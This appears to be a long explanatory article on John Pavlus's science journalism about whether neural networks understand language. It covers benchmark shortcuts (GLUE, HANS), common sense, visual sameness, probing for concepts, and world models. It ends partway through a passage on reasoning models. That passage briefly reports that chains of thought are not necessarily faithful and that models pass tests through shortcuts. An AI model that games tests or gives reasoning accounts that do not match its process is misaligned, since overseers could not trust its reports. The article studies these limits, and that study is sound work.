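# John Pavlus on the limits of understanding deep learning

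## Test scores and understanding in Pavlus's reporting, 2019 to 2021

John Pavlus is a science writer and filmmaker in Portland, Oregon. He is a contributing writer at Quanta Magazine, an editorially independent publication on mathematics and the sciences supported by the Simons Foundation. The World Economic Forum's *John Pavlus* profile also lists Scientific American, Bloomberg Businessweek and the anthology series The Best American Science and Nature Writing. His Quanta articles go back to at least 2015 and cover subjects including number theory, the physics of glass and humanoid robots. Many are about artificial intelligence, and in these he repeatedly returns to the problem that a program may answer a question correctly without having the ability the question was supposed to test.

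The programs in these articles are mostly neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units whose connection strengths come from training on data. Deep learning uses networks with many layers. A language model is a neural network trained to predict missing or next words in text. Researchers compare these systems using benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule. In *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a Quanta Magazine interview with the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, Pavlus calls benchmarks the rulers of AI in both senses, since they measure models and can also dominate the field.

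A test score is evidence of an ability only to the extent that the questions require that ability. Suppose the longest option in a multiple-choice exam is usually correct. A student who has noticed this can pass without knowing the subject, and a neural network trained on old exam papers will learn the same pattern if it helps predict the answers. Researchers call this kind of surface pattern a shortcut, or a spurious cue.

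Pavlus had already written about explaining neural networks' outputs in *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, a January 2019 interview with Been Kim of Google Brain for Quanta Magazine. Kim's method, TCAV, measures how much a human-chosen concept, such as stripes in pictures of zebras, affects a network's output. A doctor could use it to catch a cancer classifier that responds to a bluish tint in the images.

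### GLUE and BERT

Pavlus's October 2019 article in Quanta Magazine, *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?*, opens with Sam Bowman, a computational linguist at New York University. In 2017 Bowman doubted that computers were much good at understanding text, and he wanted to measure how well they did it. In April 2018 he and collaborators from the University of Washington and DeepMind introduced GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation).

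Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) built *GLUE* from nine English tasks, all based on existing data sets. Two tasks concern single sentences, testing whether a sentence is grammatical and whether a line from a film review is positive or negative. Three concern how close two sentences are in meaning, and four test inference. In Pavlus's example of inference, if a sentence reports that President Trump has arrived in Iraq to begin a week's stay, it follows that Trump is on a trip abroad. The GLUE website scored each task separately and ranked systems by the unweighted average of the nine scores. Wang and colleagues included some tasks with very little training data, in one case 634 examples, to favor models that carry general knowledge of language from one task to another.

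Wang and colleagues also knew about shortcuts. GLUE includes a small diagnostic set, outside the main score, in which a system must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. To check that set, they trained two simple classifiers that saw only the second sentence of each pair. The classifiers got 32.7% and 36.4% right, about the same as guessing among three labels, so the second sentences alone did not reveal the answers. The first release of one of the nine scored tasks had a flaw that made it easier than intended, and they replaced it.

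Neural networks at first scored no higher than 69 out of 100 on GLUE. In June 2018 OpenAI's GPT reached 72.8. In October Google introduced BERT, which reached 80.5, and Bowman told Pavlus that the field generally reacted with incredulity. GLUE had no human baseline until Bowman and a doctoral student added one in February 2019. Within a few months a Microsoft system built on BERT had passed it, and when Pavlus wrote, five systems had scored above the human baseline.

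BERT is a method for training a network before it is adapted to a particular task. Some words in a large body of text are masked at random, and training adjusts the network's connections until it predicts the missing words well. In Pavlus's example, it must supply "born" in a sentence about George Bush, Connecticut and 1946. It can use the words on both sides of the gap, whereas most earlier models read from left to right. Its architecture, the transformer, uses a mechanism called attention, which lets each layer give some words more weight than others and link words that are far apart. This pretraining is followed by fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on the task at hand. Pavlus compares the pretrained network to a prebaked pie crust that will take any filling. The disputed shortcuts arise during fine-tuning, because the network then learns from examples that people wrote for one specific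 data set.

Pavlus asks in the article, "BERT is doing something right. But what if it's for the wrong reasons?" He doesn't answer in his own voice there, and he gives the last word to Bowman, who expects the field to keep inventing harder tests and then solving them. Pavlus was less reserved in his newsletter that day, Curious For Living's *Y Kant AI Read?* (2019). "BERT can't read. Not really," he told subscribers, adding that the real story was why not. That went further than Bowman, his main source, was willing to go.

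### Two tests for shortcuts

One experiment behind the doubt comes from Niven and Kao (2019) at National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* describes a test in which each item has a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants. A warrant is the unstated premise that connects the reason to the claim. For example, the claim might be that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason that people can choose not to use Google. The correct warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google. The wrong warrant, that all other search engines redirect to Google, would support the opposite claim. In its best run, BERT chose the correct warrant 77% of the time, compared with 80% for people without training.

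Niven and Kao suspected that the wording of the warrants explained BERT's score. For each word, they counted the items in which it occurs in only one of the two warrants. The word's coverage is the share of all items that meet this condition, and its productivity is the share of those items in which the word is in the correct warrant. With two options, a word is a useful cue if its productivity is above 50%. Over the whole data set, "not" had a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%, which is the figure Pavlus reports. On the items used for the final test, its productivity was only 52%, so this word alone cannot account for BERT's score. Niven and Kao also found other cues, including "is", "do", "are" and "cannot".

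Niven and Kao then gave BERT only the warrants, which aren't enough to solve the task by reasoning about the argument. It still reached 71% in its best run. Adding the reason raised the best run to 75%, and adding the claim instead raised it to 73%. Niven and Kao add these two gains to the 71% to account for the whole 77%. This calculation is weaker than it looks because it combines best runs, and in the median run the extra text lowered the score.

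Niven and Kao's last step is more convincing. For every item, they added a copy with the claim negated, which made the wrong warrant the right one. Each cue word then appeared equally often in correct and incorrect warrants. The word "not" was still in the data but no longer predicted the answer, although Pavlus describes the patterns as "scrubbed from the data". BERT's best run fell from 77% to 53%, and its median from 71% to 50%, which is chance level. Niven and Kao conclude that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension", which is hard to dispute for this data set, with its 1,210 training examples. The argument test is not part of GLUE, however, so the result does not undermine the GLUE scores.

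Evidence on GLUE itself comes from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, whose title supplied a phrase that Pavlus used again for an essay in July 2026. They examined MNLI, one of the nine GLUE tasks, in which a system must decide whether a second sentence follows from a first. Take this pair:

*The judge was paid by the actor. The actor paid the judge.*

The second sentence follows. A system could get this right by working out who paid whom, or it could apply a cruder rule, namely to answer "follows" whenever all the words of the second sentence occur in the first. Now exchange the two people in the first sentence:

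*The actor was paid by the judge. The actor paid the judge.*

The words still match, so the crude rule still gives "follows", which is wrong this time. MNLI has few examples that would teach a model a better rule. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training examples that support the word-matching rule and 261 that contradict it.

They built a new test, HANS, around this rule and two narrower versions of it. The name, short for Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems, alludes to Clever Hans, an early 20th-century horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was following its trainer's unconscious cues. After fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT scored 84% on MNLI's own test questions. On HANS, where guessing gives 50%, its accuracy depended almost entirely on whether the shortcut gave the correct answer.

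| Shortcut: answer "follows" if the second sentence is ... | A pair on which it misleads | BERT, shortcut correct | BERT, shortcut misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| made of words from the first | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. | 95% | 16% |
| an unbroken stretch of the first | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. | 99% | 4% |
| a complete grammatical part of the first | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. | 98% | 16% |

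BERT got none of the misleading pairs built like the one about the judge and the actor right. Scores far below 50% are more informative than scores near it, because random answers would be right half the time, and a system that is nearly always wrong must be following a consistent wrong rule. People also found HANS harder than MNLI. Online workers averaged 76% on HANS and three linguists averaged 97%, but the workers' mistakes were split about equally between the misleading pairs and the others.

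McCoy and colleagues attribute BERT's failure on HANS more to its training data than to the design of the network. Earlier work had found that the same version of BERT does well on matching verbs to their subjects, so it very probably had the grammatical information, but training on MNLI had not required it to use that information. When McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT on MNLI plus 30,000 new examples of the HANS type, it scored close to 100% on all of HANS. The results were mixed when they held some sentence types back from the extra training. In one case, BERT had seen only passive sentences in which the inference fails, and it then rejected every passive in which the inference holds, apparently having exchanged one shortcut for another.

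The two experiments favor the middle position that Bowman described to Pavlus. He said that no single trick solves GLUE, though many shortcuts help, and he thought BERT had "really learned something substantial about language" while "definitely not understanding English in a comprehensive and robust way". Whether the experiments also justify saying that BERT can't read depends on how robust understanding must be to count as reading, and neither experiment can settle that.

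Pavlus's sources differ on the remedy. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute, uses an algorithm to remove examples with spurious cues from data sets, after which BERT's scores can drop considerably and human scores much less. Anna Rogers of the University of Massachusetts, Lowell, objected that a fine-tuned BERT models one task, or even one data set, rather than language as a whole. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) raised a similar objection to the benchmarks themselves in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. They argued that any such test is finite and specific, and that researchers had used GLUE scores to make claims about general ability that no finite test could support.

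The complaint has persisted since BERT. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that many rest on unclear definitions and that only 16% used statistical tests when comparing models. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) treats the usual text-only reasoning tests as obsolete because current models have saturated them.

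### Common sense

Pavlus's next article on language, Quanta Magazine's *Common Sense Comes Closer to Computers* (2020), reports an advance but begins with a failure. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, had asked the language model GPT-2 what typically starts when you drop matches on logs in a fireplace, and the model returned "ick". Choi gave nearly the same scene to her system, COMET, which produced ten guesses about why someone might do this. The first two were "wanted to start a fire" and "to make a fire".

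COMET combines two older approaches. Researchers had long tried to write common sense down as explicit facts. Cyc, for example, had accumulated more than 25 million assertions since 1984 without much effect on the field. Such collections never cover everything, and they work poorly when language is vague. Neural networks handle vague language better but, as GPT-2 showed, can get obvious things wrong. Choi's group wrote a knowledge base of everyday situations called Atomic and fine-tuned a language model on it, so that the network could make inferences about situations Atomic doesn't cover. Human evaluators found 77.5% of the new inferences plausible, compared with 86% of entries written by people. In *COMET*, Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) give 77.5% as an upper figure, for the system's first answer to each prompt.

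Pavlus tested COMET himself by typing a sentence in the style of his five-year-old daughter, "Daddy goed to work". COMET sensibly answered that Daddy wanted to make money, though nobody had programmed it to treat "goed" as "went".

Plausible answers do not show how a network arrives at them. Marcus held that COMET guesses from statistics without understanding, and he compared improving it to building a better ladder to reach the moon. Choi agreed that COMET "relies on surface patterns", but argued that good surface patterns are useful and that the task is to supply more informative ones. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University, a co-author of the HANS paper, thought the missing piece was what researchers call grounding, the link between a word and something beyond language: "The word 'apple' is not an apple." Two years later, in *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence* (Choi, 2022), Choi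 still described AI as narrow and brittle because it lacked common sense.

### Same and different

In June 2021 Pavlus extended the question from words to images in Quanta Magazine's *Same or Different?*, which concerns convolutional neural networks. These networks process a picture in layers, detecting simple features such as edges first and combinations of them later. They could outperform people at some difficult visual tasks but had trouble telling whether two shapes were identical. Matthew Ricci of Brown University explained that sameness doesn't depend on any particular feature. Two blue triangles are the same, and so are two red circles, so a network that has learned only features has no basis for judging sameness.

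In 2018 Ricci and two collaborators trained a convolutional network on pairs of irregular black outlines. Its accuracy reached up to 75% on new pairs of the same type but fell when they made the shapes larger or moved them apart. Christina Funke and Judy Borowski of the University of Tübingen then raised the number of layers from six to 50 and got above 90%, but they did not test the network on pictures from outside the data set. Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers of the University of Bristol ran that kind of test and found that thickening the outlines from one pixel to two often reduced accuracy from near perfect to barely above chance.

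The researchers drew different conclusions. Puebla thought it "very unlikely that CNNs are going to solve this problem" by themselves. Funke advised caution about claims that such networks cannot learn the concept at all, and Adam Santoro of DeepMind remarked that absence of evidence has been a poor guide in the history of neural networks. Ricci was concerned about speed, because children pick up the idea from one episode of Sesame Street and no network learned it nearly that fast.

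Two years later, Funke and Santoro's caution looked justified. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues, 2023), again coauthored by Pavlick, compared a convolutional network with a vision transformer, an image network of the same general type as BERT. Without pretraining, both stayed at chance on the outlines. The researchers then started from networks that had already learned to match 400 million images with captions. After fine-tuning on outlines alone, the transformer scored 98% on handwritten characters, 99% on colored shapes and 97% on photographs of objects. The pretrained transformers scored 80 to 90% on realistic scenes with three-dimensional objects, where lighting and rotation keep two copies of one object from matching pixel for pixel.

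The convolutional network averaged about 84% on the unfamiliar picture types and did not transfer reliably to the realistic scenes, so Puebla's narrower doubt still partly held. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025) has since weakened that doubt too, by showing that convolutional networks can also learn the relation through meta-learning, in which a system learns to learn better.

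The transformer results still show some of the old problems. One of the five fine-tuning runs on outlines generalized much worse than the others, only because of its random starting point. The transformer also used shortcuts again when the data allowed it. After fine-tuning on colored shapes, it labeled two objects of different shape "same" 89% of the time if their color and texture matched, compared with 2% after fine-tuning on gray shapes. Ricci's point about speed still holds, because Tartaglini and colleagues used 6,400 images for fine-tuning, while infants need fewer than ten examples.

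### Mitchell on analogy

Three weeks after the article on sameness, Pavlus published an interview with Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies*. Mitchell attributes such failures to networks' lack of analogy, by which she means grasping the essence of a situation by mapping it onto one you already understand. In the 1980s she and Douglas Hofstadter had built a program, Copycat, that did this with strings of letters, answering questions such as what "pqrs" should change to if "abc" changes to "abd". She argues that a deep learning network can learn to recognize bridges from millions of pictures but will never get from there to the idea of bridging the gender gap.

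Mitchell calls this limit "the barrier of meaning". AI systems imitate understanding under familiar conditions but become unreliable outside them, in her view because they do not understand their data in any humanlike sense. She granted that no one agrees on what "understand" means. She also described to Pavlus a cycle like the one in his BERT article. One group trains a network on a large set of analogy problems and reports 80% correct, another group finds statistical quirks in the data that made this possible and publishes a new set, and this repeats without end. Mitchell thinks anyone who needs thousands of training examples has already failed, because the purpose of abstraction is to learn from very few.

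That is why Mitchell valued the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. Each ARC puzzle gives two examples of a grid of colored squares and the grid it turns into. The solver has to find the rule, such as that squares of one color move right and squares of the other move left, and apply it to a new grid. The rules draw on what she calls core knowledge, which humans have more or less from birth, such as the knowledge that the world consists of objects and that one thing can be over or under another. With so few examples, she argued, there are no statistical correlations to exploit. None of the systems she had discussed could cope with ARC in 2021, although later ones have learned to solve many puzzles of this type.

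Pavlus asked whether networks would never learn to abstract. Mitchell said that some people expected abstraction to emerge from language models such as GPT-3 with enough data. "But I don't think so," she said. She cited no experiment for this judgment, and she was equally tentative about her hunch that a machine would need some kind of body to make humanlike analogies. Five years later, interviewed by Steven Strogatz in the Quanta Magazine podcast episode *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she called AI a form of "alien intelligence" and argued that researchers still lack adequate methods for measuring it.

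## Looking for meaning inside language models, 2023 to 2025

In June 2023 Pavlus told his newsletter's subscribers that he was writing about AI again after the pandemic had prompted a career detour of about two and a half years, although his two Quanta articles from mid-2021 fall within that period. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in the meantime, and Pavlus described the reaction to AI as "the latest Great Derangement of our times". He titled the issue *Dispatches from Cydonia*, after a region of Mars where people in 1976 spotted what looks like a giant face. He wrote that the face is an illusion, but that even someone who doesn't believe in it can't help seeing it. He called the release of ChatGPT AI's "face on Mars" moment, because its apparent intelligence was so captivating that nearly all discussion of the field now started from it.

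The comparison assumes that no real intelligence lies behind the impression, a question his BERT article had left open. Pavlus didn't argue for this assumption. He said he would spare readers a 12,000-word personal view, and instead listed writers who helped him keep "the actual terrain of AI" in sight. One was Melanie Mitchell, whom he had interviewed in 2021. He valued her calm. He thought she had the expertise to argue with enthusiasts and credulous researchers but had not built her public image on anger at them, and was still curious about what the technology could do.

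His remarks on AI risk and the AI companies are brief. He listed "doomerism, anti-doomerism, anti-anti-doomerism" among the things that came out of the fascination with the face. He also said he was reading Jack Clark's newsletter less since Clark cofounded Anthropic, which he nicknamed the "Trust Us This Time—No, Really—Why Are You Laughing" company, though he still thought Clark's updates on technical trends were the best. At the end he wished for a George Orwell of AI, who might write a "Shooting an Elephant" for AI safety. These jokes leave out the obvious objection that a system could do serious harm whether or not it understands anything. Pavlus has published very little on the subject since. None of the articles on his Quanta Magazine page from April 2025 to July 2026 is about AI risk, and no issue of Curious For A Living since 2016 announces AI risk as its topic.

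### Pavlick's search for concepts

In April 2024, ten months after the newsletter, Quanta Magazine published *Does AI Know What an Apple Is?*, Pavlus's interview with Ellie Pavlick, the HANS coauthor. The interview shifts the question from test scores to what happens inside the network. Pavlick, who by then worked at Google DeepMind as well as Brown, assumes that meaning involves concepts. In her view, you need a concept of an apple to use the word "apple" to mean one, and you have that concept whether or not you are talking about apples. She acknowledges that not everyone accepts this assumption.

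She therefore looks inside a language model for a structure that stands for a concept. It might be a subset of the network's connection strengths or a geometric pattern, but it must play a causal role, linking certain inputs and outputs and not others. The causal role matters because a network can contain information that it never uses. A researcher who finds a pattern that appears with the word "apple" still has to change the pattern and see whether the output changes.

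Pavlick told Pavlus about two experiments, the first of them on capital cities. A transformer represents each word as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and every layer adds further vectors to it. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) translated the running total back into a word after each layer, as though the network had stopped there. They asked GPT2-Medium, which has 24 layers, for the capital of Poland. The intermediate word was "Poland" in layers 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on, so layer 19 had added something that turned the country into its capital.

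They copied that added vector and inserted it while the model was processing a meaningless string, "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The pattern leads the model to predict "China", and nothing in it suggests that the next word should be a capital. When the copied vector replaced part of what the last six layers would normally have added, the model predicted "Beijing".

Across 248 countries and territories, the vector moved the correct capital from about 10th place to about 3rd among the words the model might produce next, and put it first 21.3% of the time. In about 37% of cases the vector had no real effect, and occasionally it produced the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues found similar vectors for capitalizing a word and for putting a verb in the past tense, but the method worked only for one-to-one relations. It was also weaker for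 capitals in a larger model, GPT-J. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) later reported a country-to-capital vector that works in GPT-J, even in ordinary sentences. Given the opening of a sentence about what to visit in Italy, the model continued with Florence without the vector and with Rome when the vector was added.

In the interview, Pavlick said the model could easily have memorized every capital separately, with the answers scattered around the network. The experiment counts against that, because a vector taken from a question about Poland would then not help with a question about China. But the link between China and Beijing must still be stored somewhere, so the experiment doesn't show that the model works out capitals without memory. Only the step that retrieves the link is shared. Her description, in which one vector retrieves Paris for France and Warsaw for Poland,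 also makes the effect sound more reliable than a success rate of 21.3%.

When the prompt already stated that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, the model copied the answer. The intermediate word was "Warsaw" by layer 16 and was never "Poland". The model therefore had two ways of reaching the same correct answer. This bears on Pavlus's recurring question, because nobody could have told from the answer alone which way the model had used.

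The second experiment is about grounding, which Pavlick had described to Pavlus in 2020 as the missing piece. By 2024 she was considering a broader notion of it. A word like "democracy" has no obvious physical referent, so its grounding might be a link to an internal concept. Color words might work similarly for a model without eyes, if it has learned how colors relate to one another.

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested this with RGB codes, which describe a color by its amounts of red, green and blue. They gave GPT-3 a prompt with 63 codes and their names. Apart from the six primary and secondary colors, these came from one region of the spectrum, such as shades of red. Then they gave it a code from elsewhere, such as navy blue, and asked for the name. (In the interview Pavlick describes the task the other way round, with the model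 supplying the code.)

Web pages are full of RGB tables, so GPT-3 could have memorized the answers. To control for this, the researchers treated the codes as points in three-dimensional space and rotated all of them together. Every name now had a wrong code, but the distances between colors stayed the same. They compare this to being lost in the woods and having someone point east and tell you it is north. You will infer that west is south, because you know how the directions relate. In a third condition, they assigned names to codes at random, which destroyed the relations too.

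GPT-3 had the correct color name among its three best answers 34% of the time with the true codes, 36% with the rotated codes and 13% with the random ones. For compass directions, which the researchers represented by the position of a 1 in a grid of zeros, the figures were 60%, 61% and 9%. Four smaller GPT-2 models did much worse. The scoring was lenient, since "red" counted as correct for "deep tuscan red". The paper's text also gives over 40% for GPT-3's single best answer on colors, while the results table gives 23%. Neither problem affects the comparison between conditions. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a look-up table could hardly explain the rotated result. This seems right, because a table of real codes would have given wrong answers.

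This is weaker evidence than the capital-city vector by Pavlick's own causal standard, though, because Patel and Pavlick observed only GPT-3's answers and did not find or alter a color space inside the model. They also note that their method covers only things that can be written as text, which leaves out most of what people perceive. Pavlus was more skeptical that relations could be enough. In *How 'Embeddings' Encode What Words Mean*, a September 2024 explainer in Quanta Magazine, he compared the lists of numbers that represent words in a language model to coordinates in interstellar space, which are meaningless except for their closeness to other known points.

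Pavlick told Pavlus that the papers exposing shallow tricks in language models had shaped her as a scientist, and that she remains suspicious even of tests she has designed carefully. She said anyone who works with these systems knows that the way they solve problems is "not as intelligent as it seems". But she objected to people who fear exaggeration so much that they dismiss the models as smoke and mirrors. She called that "a bit of a disservice", because researchers have found something new that deserves study. She answered "I don't know" to the yes-or-no question of whether a model has meaning, and said it leads the conversation to the wrong place. She would rather have a precise account of the models' behavior, and she expected the next ten years of work to be mostly unglamorous improvement of methods.

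### An oral history of the field

Quanta Magazine published Pavlus's *When ChatGPT Broke an Entire Field: An Oral History* on April 30, 2025. It consists of quotations from 19 current and former researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that develops ways for computers to process human language, linked by short narration. Several of the researchers had appeared in his earlier articles, including Yejin Choi, the three researchers who created HANS, and Sam Bowman, who had since moved to Anthropic. Pavlus spent four months on the piece. In Curious For Living's *I wrote an oral history of how LLMs ate NLP, AMA* (2025), he said it was meant to be about "the personal stuff" rather than results and findings.

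Pavlick calls the disputes that followed BERT the "understanding wars". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, recalls arguing endlessly on Twitter with people who insisted that language models understand. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller answered with a paper that imagined a hyperintelligent octopus that picks up the patterns in people's messages and reproduces them fluently, but never learns what life on land is like. They argued that a model trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning either. Bender had hoped to end the argument, but Julian Michael, then a doctoral student, replied with a paper-length blog post that he now describes as an evisceration with a smile.

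OpenAI released GPT-3 the same year. Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, planned to show his group that it had only memorized things and was "a party trick" by asking it logic questions it would fail. After repeated attempts, he had to admit to them that it was "definitely much more than a party trick". His testimony carries some weight because he was trying to show the opposite, but he doesn't give the questions or the answers. Choi gave a more measured estimate, finding that common-sense knowledge from GPT-2 was "near zero" and that about two-thirds of GPT-3's was good.

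Choi later met resistance from the other side. In late 2023 she had a paper showing that the GPT models of the time, which seemed good at multiplication, became very bad at it with three- or four-digit numbers. The paper was probably *Faith and Fate* (2023), which also tested a logic puzzle and argued mathematically that errors accumulate as a problem takes more steps. People who did no empirical research asked her whether she had done the experiments correctly. "It was almost as if I'd hurt their baby," she told Pavlus. Choi thought such work was important, but she disliked becoming the person who always said what models couldn't do, and she moved on to other problems.

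Tal Linzen of New York University and Google found it confusing to pretend that a discussion is scientific when some of the participants have a stake in a company that might be worth $50 billion. Pavlus chose this as one of his favorite quotations for the newsletter and pointed out that Linzen likes language models.

R. Thomas McCoy of Yale said that researchers who ask what an AI system can do should study systems whose training data they can inspect. Most don't, he said, and this has made them "LLM-ologists" more than scientists. The count of training examples in his HANS paper was possible only because the data was public, and outsiders can't make such a count for a commercial model. Pavlick said she was "100% guilty" of studying models whose training data she can't inspect, but saw no way to understand language without also explaining what these models do.

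Pavlus places such statements side by side without judging between them. His narration mostly supplies dates and events, and each speaker describes the same years from one position. In the epilogue he asks whether large language models were a paradigm shift and adds only that "opinions differ". Anna Rogers says no, because the underlying principle goes back to at least 2013. Bender calls the turn to chatbots a dead end, while McCoy says that some old philosophical debates have become testable. Potts, who speaks last, says that whole questions he used to study are no longer asked. The format suits a divided field and shows how personal the dispute became, but it gives readers little help in deciding whether Bender or Potts was right, because Pavlus deliberately left out most of the evidence.

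### World models and the Manhattan experiment

Pavlus's September 2025 article for Quanta Magazine, *'World Models,' an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback*, is about internal representations of how some part of the world works, which a system can use to predict what will happen. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry a "small-scale model" of reality in their heads and try out actions on it. Pavlus reports that prominent researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, believed language models must contain something similar, since they could do things nobody had trained them to do, such as playing the board game Othello.

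"The truth, at least so far as we know, is less impressive," Pavlus writes. He says today's models appear to learn "bags of heuristics", or many separate rules of thumb that may contradict one another. He compares these rules to the blind men in the parable, who each touch one part of an elephant and take it for a snake, a tree or a rope. His main evidence is a study of directions in Manhattan.

That study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on millions of routes, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. Pavlus calls the result an LLM, but these networks were never trained on ordinary text. One learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes calculated with altered street lengths, and a third from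 random walks. For new pairs of intersections, 96% to 99% of the routes they generated were valid.

A model's valid moves are weak evidence that it has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 that has seven columns and 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal next move in more than 99% of positions. The researchers therefore devised stricter tests. One checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination ahead, as a model with a coherent map should. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the model trained on random walks scored 0.50. The map that the researchers drew from the random-walk model's routes included impossible streets and flyovers.

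They then added detours. At each turn, they had a fixed chance of replacing the model's move with a random legal one, and the model had to find its way from the new position. With a 1% chance per turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route model fell from 99% to 69%. Pavlus writes that the researchers blocked 1% of the streets and that performance "cratered". His wording resembles Keyon Vafa's in MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024), but the 1% was the chance of a detour at each turn, not a share of the streets. More importantly, Pavlus omits that the random-walk model's performance hardly fell until detours became very frequent.

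A year after Pavlus's article, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) studied the same kind of networks in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They tried to read the taxi's current intersection from each network's internal state. The table's last column gives the share of intersections they could identify with at least 90% accuracy. The other columns give the share of valid routes in the original detour test.

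| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% | Intersections identified by Beckmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% | 99.6% |

The random-walk model turned out to contain an accurate map, even though its reconstructed map had looked incoherent. Beckmann and colleagues also showed that the model uses the accurate map. They subtracted the vector for the taxi's current intersection and added the vector for another. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then made the move that led to the goal from the new position, compared with none when they changed nothing and 8% when they used random intersections. This is the kind of causal evidence Pavlick asks for, and it is much stronger than the result for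 capital cities.

The illegal moves came instead from overlap between the vectors for thousands of intersections, which share a small part of the network's internal space. When the signal for the true position weakens, a wrong intersection can become the most active, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but not at the true position. This happened especially late in long rides that were still far from their destination. The training data contained hardly any such rides. Training rides typically began nine moves from the destination, while the rides used to draw the map had a median distance of 32. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already changed the test routes for a similar reason, so that poor long-range planning would not be mistaken for a bad map. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the position signal, the share of rides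 without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

Pavlus's description therefore fits the two models trained on shortest routes better than the third, although those two also had a usable internal signal for the direction of the destination. His Othello example needs a similar correction. Vafa and colleagues found that a model trained on championship games failed their tests, but one trained on synthetic games did well on them and played almost perfectly after forced detours.

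The same study found evidence for Pavlus's view in ordinary language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in a set of small seating puzzles when the clues fixed the whole arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on whether it treated two sets of clues as equivalent when they left the same arrangements possible. Vafa nevertheless said in Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that language models sometimes seem to have a world model. For example, they can say in what order to stack a marble, a beach ball and a stove pot on grass, though they have presumably never seen the question.

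Pavlus ends with the disagreement over how to build better world models. He reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI are betting on training data that includes video and 3D simulations, while Yann LeCun, then at Meta, thinks a new kind of architecture is needed. The networks in the Manhattan and Othello experiments learned more of the underlying structure without either, by training on random walks and synthetic games, which include the wrong turns and bad moves that efficient drivers and champions avoid.

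## The 2026 essay on whether AI reasons

Pavlus gave his fullest first-person view of AI in *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, published in Quanta Magazine on July 31, 2026. The essay is about reasoning models, which he calls "large reasoning models", or LRMs. These are language models trained to write out intermediate text, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. In 2022 researchers found that ordinary language models did better at simple logic and mathematics when prompted to think step by step. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first model trained to do this automatically.

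Pavlus accepts that reasoning models work. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture that, for points in a plane, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Pavlus also mentions AI's gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But studies had found reasoning models failing at simple puzzles or passing tests by using shortcuts, and he asks whether AI reasoning can be "both BS and not at the same time".

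Melanie Mitchell told Pavlus that reasoning models are more accurate than ordinary language models, that their chains of thought aren't necessarily faithful to the process that produces the answer, and that much of the text in those chains can be removed. Pavlus spends most of the essay on the last two points. They need separate evidence, because a chain of thought could describe a computation inaccurately and still be necessary to it.

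### Mazes, dots and decorative steps

Pavlus's main evidence that the text need not be meaningful comes from Subbarao Kambhampati's lab at Arizona State University. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained small networks to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. They used records of A*, a standard search algorithm, as the chains of thought because a program can check every step. One network learned from 500,000 mazes, each with the correct record and path. Another learned from the same mazes and paths, but with each record taken from a different maze. A third was given the paths without any records. The researchers also ran a smaller version of the experiment with Qwen3-8B, a language model already trained on ordinary text.

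| Training data | Small network, familiar maze type | Small network, long-corridor mazes | Qwen3-8B, familiar maze type | Qwen3-8B, long-corridor mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct records | 79.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Records from other mazes | 83.3% | 52.6% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

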